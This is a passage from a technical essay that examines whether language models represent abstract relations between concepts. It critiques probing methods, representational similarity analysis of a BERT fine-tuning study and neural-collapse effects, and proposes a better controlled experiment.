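Suppose, for example, that there are only three sentences, "Rex is a dog", "Rex is an animal" and "Rex is brown". A third of speakers believe that Rex is a brown dog, a third that he is a black dog, and a third that he is a brown cat. (We ignore the possibility that a speaker stops after one sentence.) The first group has three sentences to choose from and each of the others has two. The probability of "dog" followed by "animal" is (1/9 + 1/4 + 0)/3, or about 0.12, and the probability of "dog" twice is the same. So being a dog entails being an animal. The probability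 of "animal" twice is (1/9 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.20, but the probability of "animal" followed by "dog" is only about 0.12. So being an animal does not entail being a dog. Someone who knew only these probabilities could work out the relation and its direction.

Real speakers are not like this, because they try to say something informative. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore prove a second theorem about speakers who balance information against effort. For them, x entails y exactly when

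p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. Roughly, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself. Estimating these probabilities by counting sentences takes enormous amounts of text. The authors put the requirement at about 10¹⁰ sentences for entailments between four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and ten million times as much for ten-word sentences. A language model would have to fill the gap by generalising.

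In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. It distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance on several large datasets, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts, because entailed sentences were more probable as continuations. They then checked human writing for redundancy and found that at least 0.24% to 1.88% of sentences, depending on the source, followed from the text just before them. By their estimate, speakers who always avoid redundancy would produce such sentences at most once in about 100,000. People repeat themselves for many reasons, such as to explain something.

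The reversed result shows that the models' probabilities are sensitive to something that correlates with entailment, and the effect was generally stronger in better models. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because the researchers found out which direction worked only after seeing the results. Entailed sentences may also share more words with the text before them, which would make them more probable regardless of meaning. The researchers' sentence-length baseline does not rule out word overlap. However, they also got above-chance results on synthetic sentences built around passives and quantifiers, which are somewhat harder to explain by word overlap.

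As with grammar, learning a relation from co-occurrence doesn't imply that what was learned is not abstract. The classifiers that accepted banana–animal were not abstract because they scored each word separately, not because their data came from text. The 2022 proof shows that text statistics could in principle support something much better.

### Separating what the probe learned from what the model contains

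Even if a model has an abstract concept of a relation, a probe may succeed without using it. Barez and colleagues recommend that probing studies report a control-task baseline, use the simplest adequate probe, and repeat the work with different random seeds and data splits. A probe for relations also needs several of the further checks in the table, because each can miss shortcuts that another would catch.

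| Check | False explanation it can rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The score is due to chance or to fitting noise | Memorised words |
| Control task | The probe could memorise any labels for these words | Detection of category words |
| Description length | The probe succeeds only because it is large or has a lot of data | Any simple shortcut |
| Untrained model | The network's design would give the same score without training | Word associations learned in training |
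| Single-word baseline | One word gives away the label | Two separate clues, one from each word |
| Lexical split | The probe memorised words | Detection of category words |
| Mismatched pairs | The probe judges each word separately | Relatedness, as in leash–animal |

To check whether a probe's score came from noise, researchers reassign the labels at random among the examples and train the probe again. If the score came from noise, the probe should do about as well with the shuffled labels. A large drop in the score does not rule out lexical memorisation, however, because shuffling also destroys the connection between words and labels. Suppose half of the pairs in a dataset are category pairs, and "animal" is the second word in 40 of them and in no other pairs. A probe that memorises "animal" gets all 40 right. After shuffling, only about 20 of the 40 still have the category label, so memorising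 "animal" no longer helps. The probe's score falls to chance, just as it would if the probe had been detecting the relation.

**Control tasks.** Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, solved this problem by randomising the labels word by word instead of example by example. They worked on parts of speech, where, as noted earlier, a probe may succeed just by recognising particular words. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Walk" might always count as an adjective. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang then define

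selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe classified 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network was very slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal, since it scored 71.2% on the control task with 45 possible labels.

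One could do the same for relations by giving each second word a random relation label. "Animal" might always be labelled part–whole and "wheel" category. High selectivity would show that real relations are easier to learn than arbitrary labels, but it would not rule out a probe that only detects category words. "Animal", "vehicle" and "tool" have similar vectors and the same real label, so a probe can learn one rule for all of them. Their random labels differ, so in the random task the probe has to learn each word separately. A category-word detector would therefore score much higher on the real task than on the random one, which would give it high selectivity.

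Control tasks have had other critics. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), randomness and fixed labels together make the task rather trivial and nothing like natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it must have the same label every time. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that used prompts instead of a separate classifier and scored 74.48% on a control task, even though other tests had suggested that the method learned little. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, since the model's vectors contain word identity, which determines the label.

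Researchers now adapt the idea to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning help it recover an answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they detected something besides position.

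The equivalent for relations would be to shuffle labels only among pairs with the same second word. If every pair ending in "animal" in a dataset like BLESS has the same label, shuffling leaves the labels unchanged, so the probe's score stays the same. This would show that the dataset cannot be used to distinguish a probe that reads the relation from one that has memorised "animal".

**Description length.** Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has both the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability of P, sending the label costs

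−log₂ P bits

A label with a probability of 0.95 takes about 0.07 bits to send, and one with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit. But Bob does not have Alice's probe, and sending it takes bits too. In one version of the method, Alice sends a small block of labels without compression, both train a probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next block. They repeat this with more data each time. If the vectors have a clear structure that matches the labels, the probe becomes accurate early and the whole message is short.

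On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the control task's random labels than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random labels had a longer description length, at 267 kilobits against 163 when the probe's weights are sent directly. Accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random labels better. One layer up, the description lengths were 470 kilobits for the random labels and 85 for the real ones. Voita and Titov also found that description lengths were stable across ten sizes and types of probe, whereas accuracies varied a lot. Even so, a short description shows only that a simple rule works, and that rule could be as simple as "accept any pair with a category word in the second slot".

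If a probe does as well on a network with random weights as on the trained model, its score cannot be evidence of what the model learned in training. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings. The two probes differed more in selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task that gives each word a random label. Selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on word identity.

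Voita and Titov made a similar comparison for relations. In "The shaman cured him with herbs", for example, the probe had to choose from 19 labels the one that identifies the herbs as the instrument and the shaman as the one who used them. With vectors from ELMo's first layer, the probe was right 75.2% of the time. When they replaced all the weights above the word embeddings with random ones, it was still right 69.1% of the time. Training those weights therefore added only about six points. The random network kept ELMo's trained embeddings, so much of the 69.1% may come from information about individual words.

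**Single-word baselines and lexical splits.** The experiments by Levy and colleagues can be repeated on language models, but the single-word baseline has to be adapted. In a transformer, the vector at "car" in "A wheel is part of a car" may already contain information about "wheel". To test how well "car" alone predicts the relation, researchers have to run it through the model without the other word. Lexical splits can be used unchanged, and they make a word-by-word control task pointless, since a probe can't learn the random label of a word that is absent from its training data.

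*Beyond Decodability* offers another way to separate words from structure. It predicts vectors from a list of features, rather than labels from vectors, then removes one kind of feature and measures how much worse the prediction becomes. Removing grammatical features made the prediction of BERT's vectors worse even when the features for individual words remained. The vectors therefore contained some grammatical information beyond what the words alone supplied, though the words accounted for more. Nobody seems to have published the same analysis for relations between concepts, though it would be well worth doing.

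### Word identity in current models

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether models newer and larger than ELMo and BERT represent meaning instead of individual words. They studied Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two recent models that produce vectors for search and text comparison. Linear probes could easily identify the word at a given position in the early layers. Their accuracy fell to its lowest in the middle layers, partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the end. The middle layers were not especially good at representing meaning either, since performance on several kinds of task that depend on a text's meaning also dipped or stalled there.

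In another experiment, the researchers compared a sentence with a paraphrase of it and with a sentence that used mostly the same words but meant something different. The paraphrase's vector should have been closer to the original's, but often it was not, and this happened in every part of the network. The two models for text comparison were almost perfect when the different sentence named a different person or thing. They did poorly when it changed only an attribute or a relation, such as who did what to whom or where one object was relative to another.

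This experiment measured distances between vectors, so it does not show whether the models had information about relations that a probe or their own later layers could have used. The presence of word identity also does not prove that any given probe relies on it. But the shortcut that Levy and colleagues found in 2015 is still available in much larger models, and high accuracy for relations does not rule it out if the study used neither a lexical split nor a test on mismatched pairs.

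## Does clustering by relation type show an abstract concept?

Gawin's study of BERT assumes that clustering by relation type shows an abstract concept, since it defines relational competence as closeness between the vectors of pairs that share a relation. Gawin found almost no such clustering in pretrained BERT, but a great deal after fine-tuning on labelled relations. This is why the title describes relational structure in BERT as "inducible, not emergent".

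Clustering by relation type does not by itself show that a model has an abstract concept of the relation. Training on relation labels makes vectors cluster by label, whatever cue the model uses to tell the labels apart. A relation can also be perfectly decodable from vectors that don't cluster by it.

### The BERT study

Gawin took 3,600 pairs of concepts from ConceptNet, a large public database of everyday knowledge in which a labelled link joins each pair. The sample had 400 pairs for each of nine labels, and Gawin grouped the labels into three classes of 1,200 pairs each.

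| Class | ConceptNet labels | F1 before fine-tuning | F1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | is-a, defined-as, distinct-from | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Part–whole | part-of, has-a, made-of | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Functional | used-for, causes, capable-of | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Each input was the two concepts with a separator between them and no surrounding sentence. BERT puts a special marker, the classification token or CLS, at the start of every input, and researchers often use the vector at this marker as a summary of the whole input. Gawin left BERT unchanged and trained a logistic regression probe on the CLS vectors of 70% of the pairs, then tested it on the other 30%. The probe classified 79% of the test pairs correctly. Gawin then fine-tuned BERT on the same task, and accuracy rose to 90%.

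The study also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a classifier achieves. Guessing among three equally common classes gives 33% accuracy, so 79% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.68. After fine-tuning, kappa was 0.85.

These figures measure performance. To measure competence, Gawin used *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience that compares the pattern of similarities among a system's internal states with the pattern a hypothesis predicts. Researchers also use RSA to choose the parts of a model that make up its "concept vectors" (described in a later section), so the method's limits matter beyond this study.

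### How RSA works

Suppose we have CLS vectors for four pairs. Wheel–car and petal–rose are part–whole pairs, and dog–animal and rose–flower are taxonomic. RSA first compares every vector with every other, which makes six comparisons. Gawin's measure of dissimilarity is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

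The hypothesis then supplies a target for each comparison. Two pairs from the same class should be alike, so the target is 0, and two pairs from different classes should differ, so it is 1. With invented dissimilarities, in order of size, the result might look like this:

| Comparison | Dissimilarity | Rank | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| petal–rose, rose–flower | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| wheel–car, petal–rose | 0.20 | 2 | 0 |
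| dog–animal, rose–flower | 0.30 | 3 | 0 |
| petal–rose, dog–animal | 0.40 | 4 | 1 |
| wheel–car, dog–animal | 0.50 | 5 | 1 |
| wheel–car, rose–flower | 0.60 | 6 | 1 |

The last step is to compute Spearman's rank correlation between the dissimilarities and the targets. This replaces the values in each column with their ranks, giving tied values the average of their ranks, and correlates the two sets of ranks. Here the two 0s get rank 1.5 and the four 1s get rank 4.5, and the correlation is 0.41. Petal–rose and rose–flower lower the correlation because they share a word and a topic, which makes them more similar to each other than any other two pairs in the table, although their relations differ.

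If that comparison moved down to third place, the two matching comparisons would rank first and second, as the hypothesis predicts, and the correlation would be 0.83. This is the highest possible value, because six different ranks cannot exactly match a target that has only two values.

In Gawin's data the correlation was 0.04 before fine-tuning and 0.77 after. In the fine-tuned model it began to climb steeply at layer 5, passed 0.7 by layer 8 and stayed above 0.75 from layer 9 to layer 12. In two-dimensional maps of the vectors, the three classes overlapped everywhere before fine-tuning and formed recognisable groups afterwards, with the functional pairs in two separate clusters.

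### How high can the score go?

A correlation of 0.77 is close to the maximum possible. A comparison matches when both concept pairs belong to the same class, and p is the share of comparisons that match. All the comparisons are ranked from least to most dissimilar, with their positions spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the ranking is perfect, the matching comparisons fill the stretch from 0 to p, with an average position of p/2, and the others fill the stretch from p to 1, with an average position of (1 + p)/2. The gap between the averages is therefore ½, whatever p is.

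The correlation between a two-valued target and a position is this gap, times the standard deviation of the target, divided by the standard deviation of the positions. The first standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) and the second is √(1/12), so

maximum = ½ × √(p(1 − p)) / √(1/12) = √(3p(1 − p))

With three classes of equal size, about a third of comparisons match, and the maximum is √(2/3), or about 0.82. (The toy example reached 0.83 because it had only six comparisons.)

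The scores can also be converted to probabilities. Let A be the chance that a randomly chosen matching comparison is more similar than a randomly chosen non-matching one. The gap in average position is A − ½, so the correlation is (2A − 1) times the maximum. If Gawin's analysis used the three classes in equal numbers, fine-tuning raised A from about 52% (a score of 0.04) to about 97% (a score of 0.77), so the vectors went from almost no order by class to almost perfect order.

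Gawin concludes that pretraining gave BERT usable signals about relations, but that supervised training organised them into concepts. Gawin compares this to child development, where children often need examples and guided attention to learn relational categories. On this account, the probe succeeded before fine-tuning through "association without abstraction".

### What else could have sorted the pairs?

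However, the study does not separate association from abstraction. The test pairs were new, but Gawin does not say whether the words in them were. If "animal" was the second word in many taxonomic pairs in both the training and test sets, lexical memorisation could account for part of the 79%.

The classifier may also have had a cruder cue. ConceptNet's used-for and capable-of pairs often end in a verb, as in stove–cook or dog–bark, while taxonomic and part–whole pairs mostly end in a noun. A classifier could therefore recognise many functional pairs from the second concept's part of speech, with no information about the first. Functional pairs scored highest both before and after fine-tuning, which is consistent with the cue helping but doesn't prove it. A probe trained on the second concept alone would have shown whether it did.

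The study's only control shuffled the labels among the pairs, and accuracy fell to about a third. This rules out a chance fit but not a shortcut, such as memorised words or the verb cue. Gawin also takes the control as support for the RSA results, but gives no RSA figure for the shuffled labels.

Another problem is that the classes combine relations that a model could have clear concepts of and still keep apart. Part-of runs from part to whole, as in wheel–car, and has-a runs from whole to part, as in car–wheel. Distinct-from links concepts that exclude each other, which is not the relation between a dog and an animal. If pretrained BERT had grouped the pairs perfectly by the nine original labels but placed the groups at random, only a third of the matching comparisons would be between pairs with the same label. The score would then be about 0.27, barely a third of the maximum. But the actual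 score of 0.04 is far lower, so by this measure pretrained BERT did not group the pairs neatly by label either.

BERT is also an old and small model, with about 110 million weights. Gawin suggests repeating the work on Llama and Gemma, and we can't predict the results for those models from the results for BERT.

### Perfect information without clusters

A more basic problem with inferring missing competence from scattered vectors is that a relation can be decodable without clustering, as the six invented word pairs in the first section illustrated. A larger hypothetical example shows how this affects an RSA score. The model's vectors have 768 numbers each, like BERT's. The first number is +1 for every part–whole pair and −1 for every taxonomic pair. The other 767 don't depend on the relation, and we can treat them as random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

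A classifier that reads the first number is always right. Researchers would not need to know in advance which number to use. Given more than 768 labelled examples, an ordinary least-squares fit would put all its weight on the first number, since no other combination reproduces the labels exactly.

RSA can compare these vectors by their cosine, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the vectors' lengths. The lengths here are all nearly equal, so differences in the cosine come almost entirely from the sum. The first product is +1 if the two pairs share a relation and −1 if they don't. The other 767 products add up to a random total with a standard deviation of √767, or about 27.7. Sharing a relation therefore raises the sum by 2, which is less than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation.

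The ordinary correlation between the cosine and the relation is 1/√768, or 0.036. Converting values to ranks multiplies this by about 0.98, which gives a rank correlation of 0.035. This is slightly lower than the score Gawin reports for pretrained BERT.

If we next multiply the first number in every vector by 10 and leave the rest unchanged, the RSA score rises almost to its maximum, which is 0.87 for two equally common relations. But the scaling adds no information, since a probe can undo it by dividing one of its weights by 10.

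| | First number is ±1 | First number is ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| Its contribution to the sum | ±1 | ±100 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| Chance that a matching comparison is more similar (A) | 52% | Over 99.9% |
| Rank correlation | 0.035 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that reads the first number | 100% | 100% |

The example shows that a jump from 0.04 to 0.77 could happen without a model gaining a concept, if a signal already present became larger relative to everything else in the vector. Pretrained BERT doesn't match this imaginary model exactly, because the probe on its vectors was right 79% of the time rather than always.

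Something similar happens in real models. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) divides labelled vectors into non-overlapping clusters that each contain only one label. In the last layer of a very small BERT, separating the parts of speech took 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards, but a probe's accuracy barely changed, from 90.8% to 91.7%. In another task, sorting questions into 50 types, the number of clusters fell from 399 to 51 and accuracy rose from 68% to 84%. A simpler arrangement can therefore come with much more usable information or hardly any more, and we can't tell which from the arrangement alone.

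One way to fix the measure is to check how tightly examples of a class cluster along only the directions that separate the classes. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) applies this measure to networks trained without labels. By this standard, the examples of each class in the 768-number example cluster completely, even before the multiplication by 10.

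### Why training on labels produces clusters

High RSA is not good evidence for a concept when it follows training on the same labels that define the target, just as low RSA is weak evidence against one.

Fine-tuning adds a layer to BERT that computes a score for each class from the CLS vector, and training adjusts all the weights to make the correct class more probable. A part–whole pair is most likely to be classified correctly when its vector points as far as possible towards the weights for part–whole and away from the weights for the other classes. If the network can produce any vector up to some maximum length, the best solution is to map every part–whole pair to one point, every taxonomic pair to a second and every functional pair to a third, with the three points as far apart as possible, at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

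Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this *neural collapse*. They found that when networks kept training after they had stopped making errors on their training data, the vectors for examples of the same class became almost identical. With K classes, the cosine between two class averages, measured from the centre of all the data, approaches −1/(K − 1). For three classes this is −½, so Gawin's dissimilarity would be 0 within a class and 1.5 between classes. The RSA target has 0 and 1 in the same places, and a rank correlation is unaffected by the difference between 1 and 1.5. Fine-tuning therefore pushes the vectors towards the arrangement that Gawin treats as the sign of competence.

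A network's vectors can cluster by label even when the labels are meaningless. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes and replaced every label with a random one, so that a single "class" might contain frogs, lorries and ships. Large enough networks memorised all the labels, and their vectors collapsed into ten tight, evenly spaced groups. Because the labels were random, these groups are not evidence that the networks had formed ten concepts.

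The comparison with BERT is limited because collapse concerns training data, and Zhu and colleagues stress that it doesn't automatically extend to new examples. In their experiments, three training methods all produced collapse, but accuracy on new pictures differed notably between them. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports settings in which more collapse on the training data accompanied worse results on test data and on new tasks. BERT also differs from a network that had memorised random labels, which would be at chance on new examples. Fine-tuned BERT classified 90% of new pairs correctly, so it must have learned something that generalises. But a cue such as a final verb would also generalise to new pairs, and would pull functional pairs together as effectively as a concept of function.

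The other limit is that full collapse takes long training and favourable conditions. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), which looks for collapse in language models, lists balanced classes and noise-free labels among the requirements. Gawin's classes were balanced, but researchers usually fine-tune BERT for only a few passes through the data. Even so, groups with different labels start moving apart well before collapse is complete. Zhou and Srikumar found that they did so steadily over the usual three passes in a BERT of the size Gawin used, even though a linear boundary could already separate them at the start.

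### What dominates the distance between two vectors?

Another reason to distrust the low score before fine-tuning is that BERT's pretraining never requires the cosine between two CLS vectors to reflect similarity in meaning. Pretraining uses the CLS vector to predict whether one passage follows another. Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych made this point in 2019 when they introduced Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained specifically to make such distances meaningful. They found that raw CLS vectors matched people's judgements of sentence similarity less well than averages of older word vectors did.

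So Gawin's comparison of the CLS vector before and after fine-tuning is uneven. Before fine-tuning, the vector had not been trained to represent concept pairs, and the input contained no question about how the two concepts were related. After fine-tuning, the new layer had to predict the class from that vector.

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) uses both probes and RSA and explains how they differ. RSA involves no training, so it cannot overfit, but it is sensitive to signals in the vectors that may play no part in the model's behaviour. A probe can learn to ignore those signals.

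*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem remains even when every signal matters to the model's behaviour. It describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, an easy one that was a simple linear function of the input numbers and a hard one that was a complicated combination of them. The network reported both perfectly, even on inputs it had never seen. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variation among the vectors and the hard one for only about 5%. When plotted along the directions with the most variation, the vectors formed clear clusters by the easy feature and showed hardly any trace of the hard one.

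RSA gave misleading results in the same experiments. The network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and quite unlike those that computed only the hard one. Even networks that had learned the same hard task didn't look particularly similar to each other.

Lampinen and colleagues trace part of this gap to the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and these take up more of the representation. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a complicated feature, such as the exclusive-or of two inputs (true when exactly one of them is true), in several ways. Each way draws different intermediate boundaries and produces a different pattern of similarities, so the variation due to the feature spreads over many dimensions.

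Topic is probably an easier feature than relation in Gawin's data. A single word often shows that a pair is about vehicles, but whether one thing is part of another depends on both words. If topic is easier, vectors would probably cluster by topic even in a model that had learned the relation thoroughly. The networks in these experiments were far simpler than BERT, though Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers.

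Lampinen and colleagues also give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which computes with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result looks like gibberish to anyone without the key, but the computation is correct and fully systematic. A system therefore doesn't need readable, tidily arranged internal states to compute something. Homomorphic encryption is very slow, which suggests why real networks might use simpler formats, and Lampinen and colleagues do not advise giving up on the analysis of representations. The patterns RSA detects are often real and often affect behaviour. Their warning is about what RSA fails to detect, and Gawin's argument about pretrained BERT relies on RSA not detecting a pattern.

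### Shared directions instead of clusters

An abstract concept might also appear in the geometry as a consistent direction instead of closeness. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) defines abstraction this way. In a network that has seen red and blue squares and circles, one difference vector runs from the average vector for red circles to the average for red squares, and another does the same for the blue shapes. The abstraction score, α, is the cosine between the two differences. If α is 1, going from circle to square means moving in the same direction whatever the colour.

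The six invented word pairs in the first section's table have a perfect score. Wheel–car had the vector (1, 6) and taxi–vehicle had (−1, 6), so the step from category to part–whole is (2, 0) for vehicles, as it is for plants and animals. RSA would have scored these pairs poorly, even though the relation had the same direction for every topic.

This score says more about abstraction than clustering does because it predicts whether a probe will work outside the topic on which it was trained. Yang and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a probe trained on red shapes makes errors on blue shapes at a rate of about

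Φ(−α × d / 2σ)

where d is the distance between the average vectors for blue squares and blue circles, σ is the spread of the blue vectors along the probe's direction, and Φ gives the area under a normal curve to the left of a value. If d is four times σ, a probe makes about 2% errors when α is 1, 16% when it is 0.5, and 50%, which is no better than guessing, when it is 0.

Labels can also produce a high α. In the simplest networks Yang and colleagues analyse, which have no nonlinear steps, training with clean labels for shape and colour always ends with a score of 1, no matter how much the raw inputs mix the two. In networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear step, the arrangement of the inputs matters more. The score also depends on where researchers measure it. In the MLPs of Gemma 4, a current Google model, removing the nonlinear step just before the measurement made the directions more parallel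 for all 18 concepts tested. These concepts were language contrasts, such as English "man" and Spanish "hombre", not relations like parthood. A high score would be much more interesting in a model that has not been fine-tuned on relations than in one trained on relation labels.

### Does fine-tuning create structure or expose it?

"Inducible" could mean that fine-tuning built something BERT lacked, or that it amplified something BERT already had. The 768-number example involves only amplification. Gawin's phrase "inducible, not emergent" suggests that fine-tuning built something new, but the study's own probe reached 79% accuracy on the vectors before any fine-tuning, so at least some of the information that separates the classes came from pretraining.

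Merchant and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a conservative process. They fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions from a passage, and analyzing grammatical structure. Before and after fine-tuning, they trained probes to classify the relation between two nouns in a sentence. The F1 score was 79.5 before fine-tuning and 78.8, 79.1 and 77.0 after. The first two changes are about as large as the variation between training runs. Gawin cites this paper for the claim that BERT represents semantic relations substantially better after fine-tuning, but the paper's scores fell slightly.

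In the same study, baseline probes scored 58.8 on BERT's word embeddings alone and 39.0 on a BERT with random weights. Pretraining evidently put a good deal of information about relations into the layers above the embeddings. None of the three tasks consisted of naming relations, however, so the study doesn't show what fine-tuning on relations would do. Such fine-tuning may change deeper layers than usual. For sentence inference and question answering, BERT changed mostly in its top layers, whereas the structure in Gawin's fine-tuned model began to appear at layer 5. Fine-tuning on grammatical structure also reached that deep.

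Zhou and Srikumar likewise found that fine-tuning moved the groups for different labels apart while largely preserving their relative positions. If the same holds for relations, the clusters found after fine-tuning would partly reflect an arrangement that pretraining produced.

Fine-tuning may both reuse existing features and create new ones. An experiment in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates these possibilities. A transformer first learns to multiply numbers and give the remainder after division by 33, 145 or 194, and is then fine-tuned on other divisors. For 55, which shares a prime factor with 33 and another with 145, it can use features it already has. For 49, which shares no prime factor with any of the original divisors, it may have to learn new ones. The corresponding question for BERT is whether fine-tuning can represent parthood using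 features the model already has or has to create new ones.

Training can produce structure that no label describes. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language. Each input named a shade and a variety of shape, such as "dark red" and "small circle", and the correct output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels did not link "red circle" to "red square" any more closely than to "blue star".

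Zhao and colleagues then used RSA to compare the vectors with two rival targets. One counted the attributes that two inputs shared, and the other recorded only whether they had the same label. Early in training the vectors matched the first target closely, with a correlation near 1 in some models, so the vectors for red things resembled each other although no label stood for redness alone. With more training this structure faded and the vectors moved towards the second target, as expected under neural collapse. Both stages were strongest in the largest models. The early stage also appeared in two more complicated languages, including one in which the relevant word depended on the grammatical structure of the input.

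This makes "emergent" and "inducible" look less like alternatives. Training on the same labels first produced structure that the labels did not describe, then erased it. Fine-tuning on three broad classes could similarly blur a distinction between part-of and made-of that a model had learned in pretraining. One caveat is that these models saw the same examples thousands of times, while a language model sees most of its training text only once or a few times.

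There is also evidence of organised geometry in large models without fine-tuning. A theoretical study, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), finds that learning to predict the next word arranges vectors along a set of main directions that correspond to concepts. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared 23 pretrained models from six families, with up to 32 billion weights. The study put about 300 words into the same short phrases and recorded which words' vectors lay close together. The patterns were similar across models, and word co-occurrence statistics could not fully explain the similarity. This counts against the general claim that models need labels to develop organised conceptual structure. It does not show that these models group pairs by relation, because the study compared single concepts such as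 "wheel" and "car", not the link between them.

### A test that could decide

Training on labels makes examples with the same label cluster, so a better experiment would look at relations that the labels left out. It would also need a comparison with labels that correspond to no concept.

Work on grammar provides a partial precedent. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on sentences whose labels fitted two rules equally well, one based on linguistic structure and the other on a superficial feature. The researchers checked that a model could represent both features before testing which rule it had adopted. Models preferred the linguistic rule only after a great deal of pretraining. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues (2021) found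 that the ease of extracting a feature after pretraining and the amount of evidence for it in the fine-tuning data predict how strongly it influences a fine-tuned model's decisions. If parthood is already easy to extract from BERT, a few labelled examples should be enough.

One could keep Gawin's nine relation labels but fine-tune on only six, two from each class: is-a with defined-as, part-of with made-of, and used-for with capable-of. The other three, has-a, distinct-from and causes, would stay out of training. No word in the test pairs should appear in the training pairs.

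Has-a would be the most informative of the three. A model that identifies part–whole pairs by a typical whole, such as "car", in the second slot would misplace car–wheel, where the whole comes first. The training data would already include both orders, because part-of puts the part first and made-of puts the whole first, as in statue–bronze. There would therefore be no reason for a model with a general concept of part and whole to exclude has-a. Distinct-from would be less informative, because it was never clear that it belonged with is-a.

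Other copies of BERT would learn arbitrary groupings of the same six labels, such as is-a with used-for, part-of with defined-as, and made-of with capable-of. Of the 15 ways to divide six labels into three pairs, eight keep none of the real pairs together, so one could try all eight. This is a much better control than shuffling labels among examples. An arbitrary grouping of whole labels corresponds to no single relation, but it still has a pattern that carries over to new examples, so a model can learn it properly and its vectors can cluster.

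| Measurement | If fine-tuning exposes a concept of part and whole | If fine-tuning only gathers whatever shares a label |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples needed | Far fewer for the real grouping | About as many for both |
| RSA on the labels used in training | High for both | High for both |
| Position of has-a pairs | Close to part-of and made-of after training on the real grouping | No closer than after training on arbitrary groupings |

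The middle row is the measurement Gawin reports, and it comes out the same either way. The other two measurements could give different results. If the real grouping were easier to learn but has-a pairs did not join the part–whole cluster, pretraining would have supplied useful cues about each label without a common representation of part and whole. If has-a pairs did join the cluster, with unfamiliar words and the order reversed, detecting verbs or memorising words could not explain the result, and the clustering would be evidence of something abstract.

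## When a linear map can read off a model's answer, what has been decoded?

For many relations, researchers can find a single linear map that turns a model's vector for one member of a pair into the model's answer for the other. A map for capitals, for example, turns the vector for "France" into "Paris", and also works for countries that researchers did not use to find it. This seems to be better evidence of a relational concept than a cluster is, because the map has to produce the other member of the pair. It shows that the vector for "France" contains usable facts about France, but not that the model represents the relation "capital of", because maps for different relations are partly interchangeable.

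### King, man and woman

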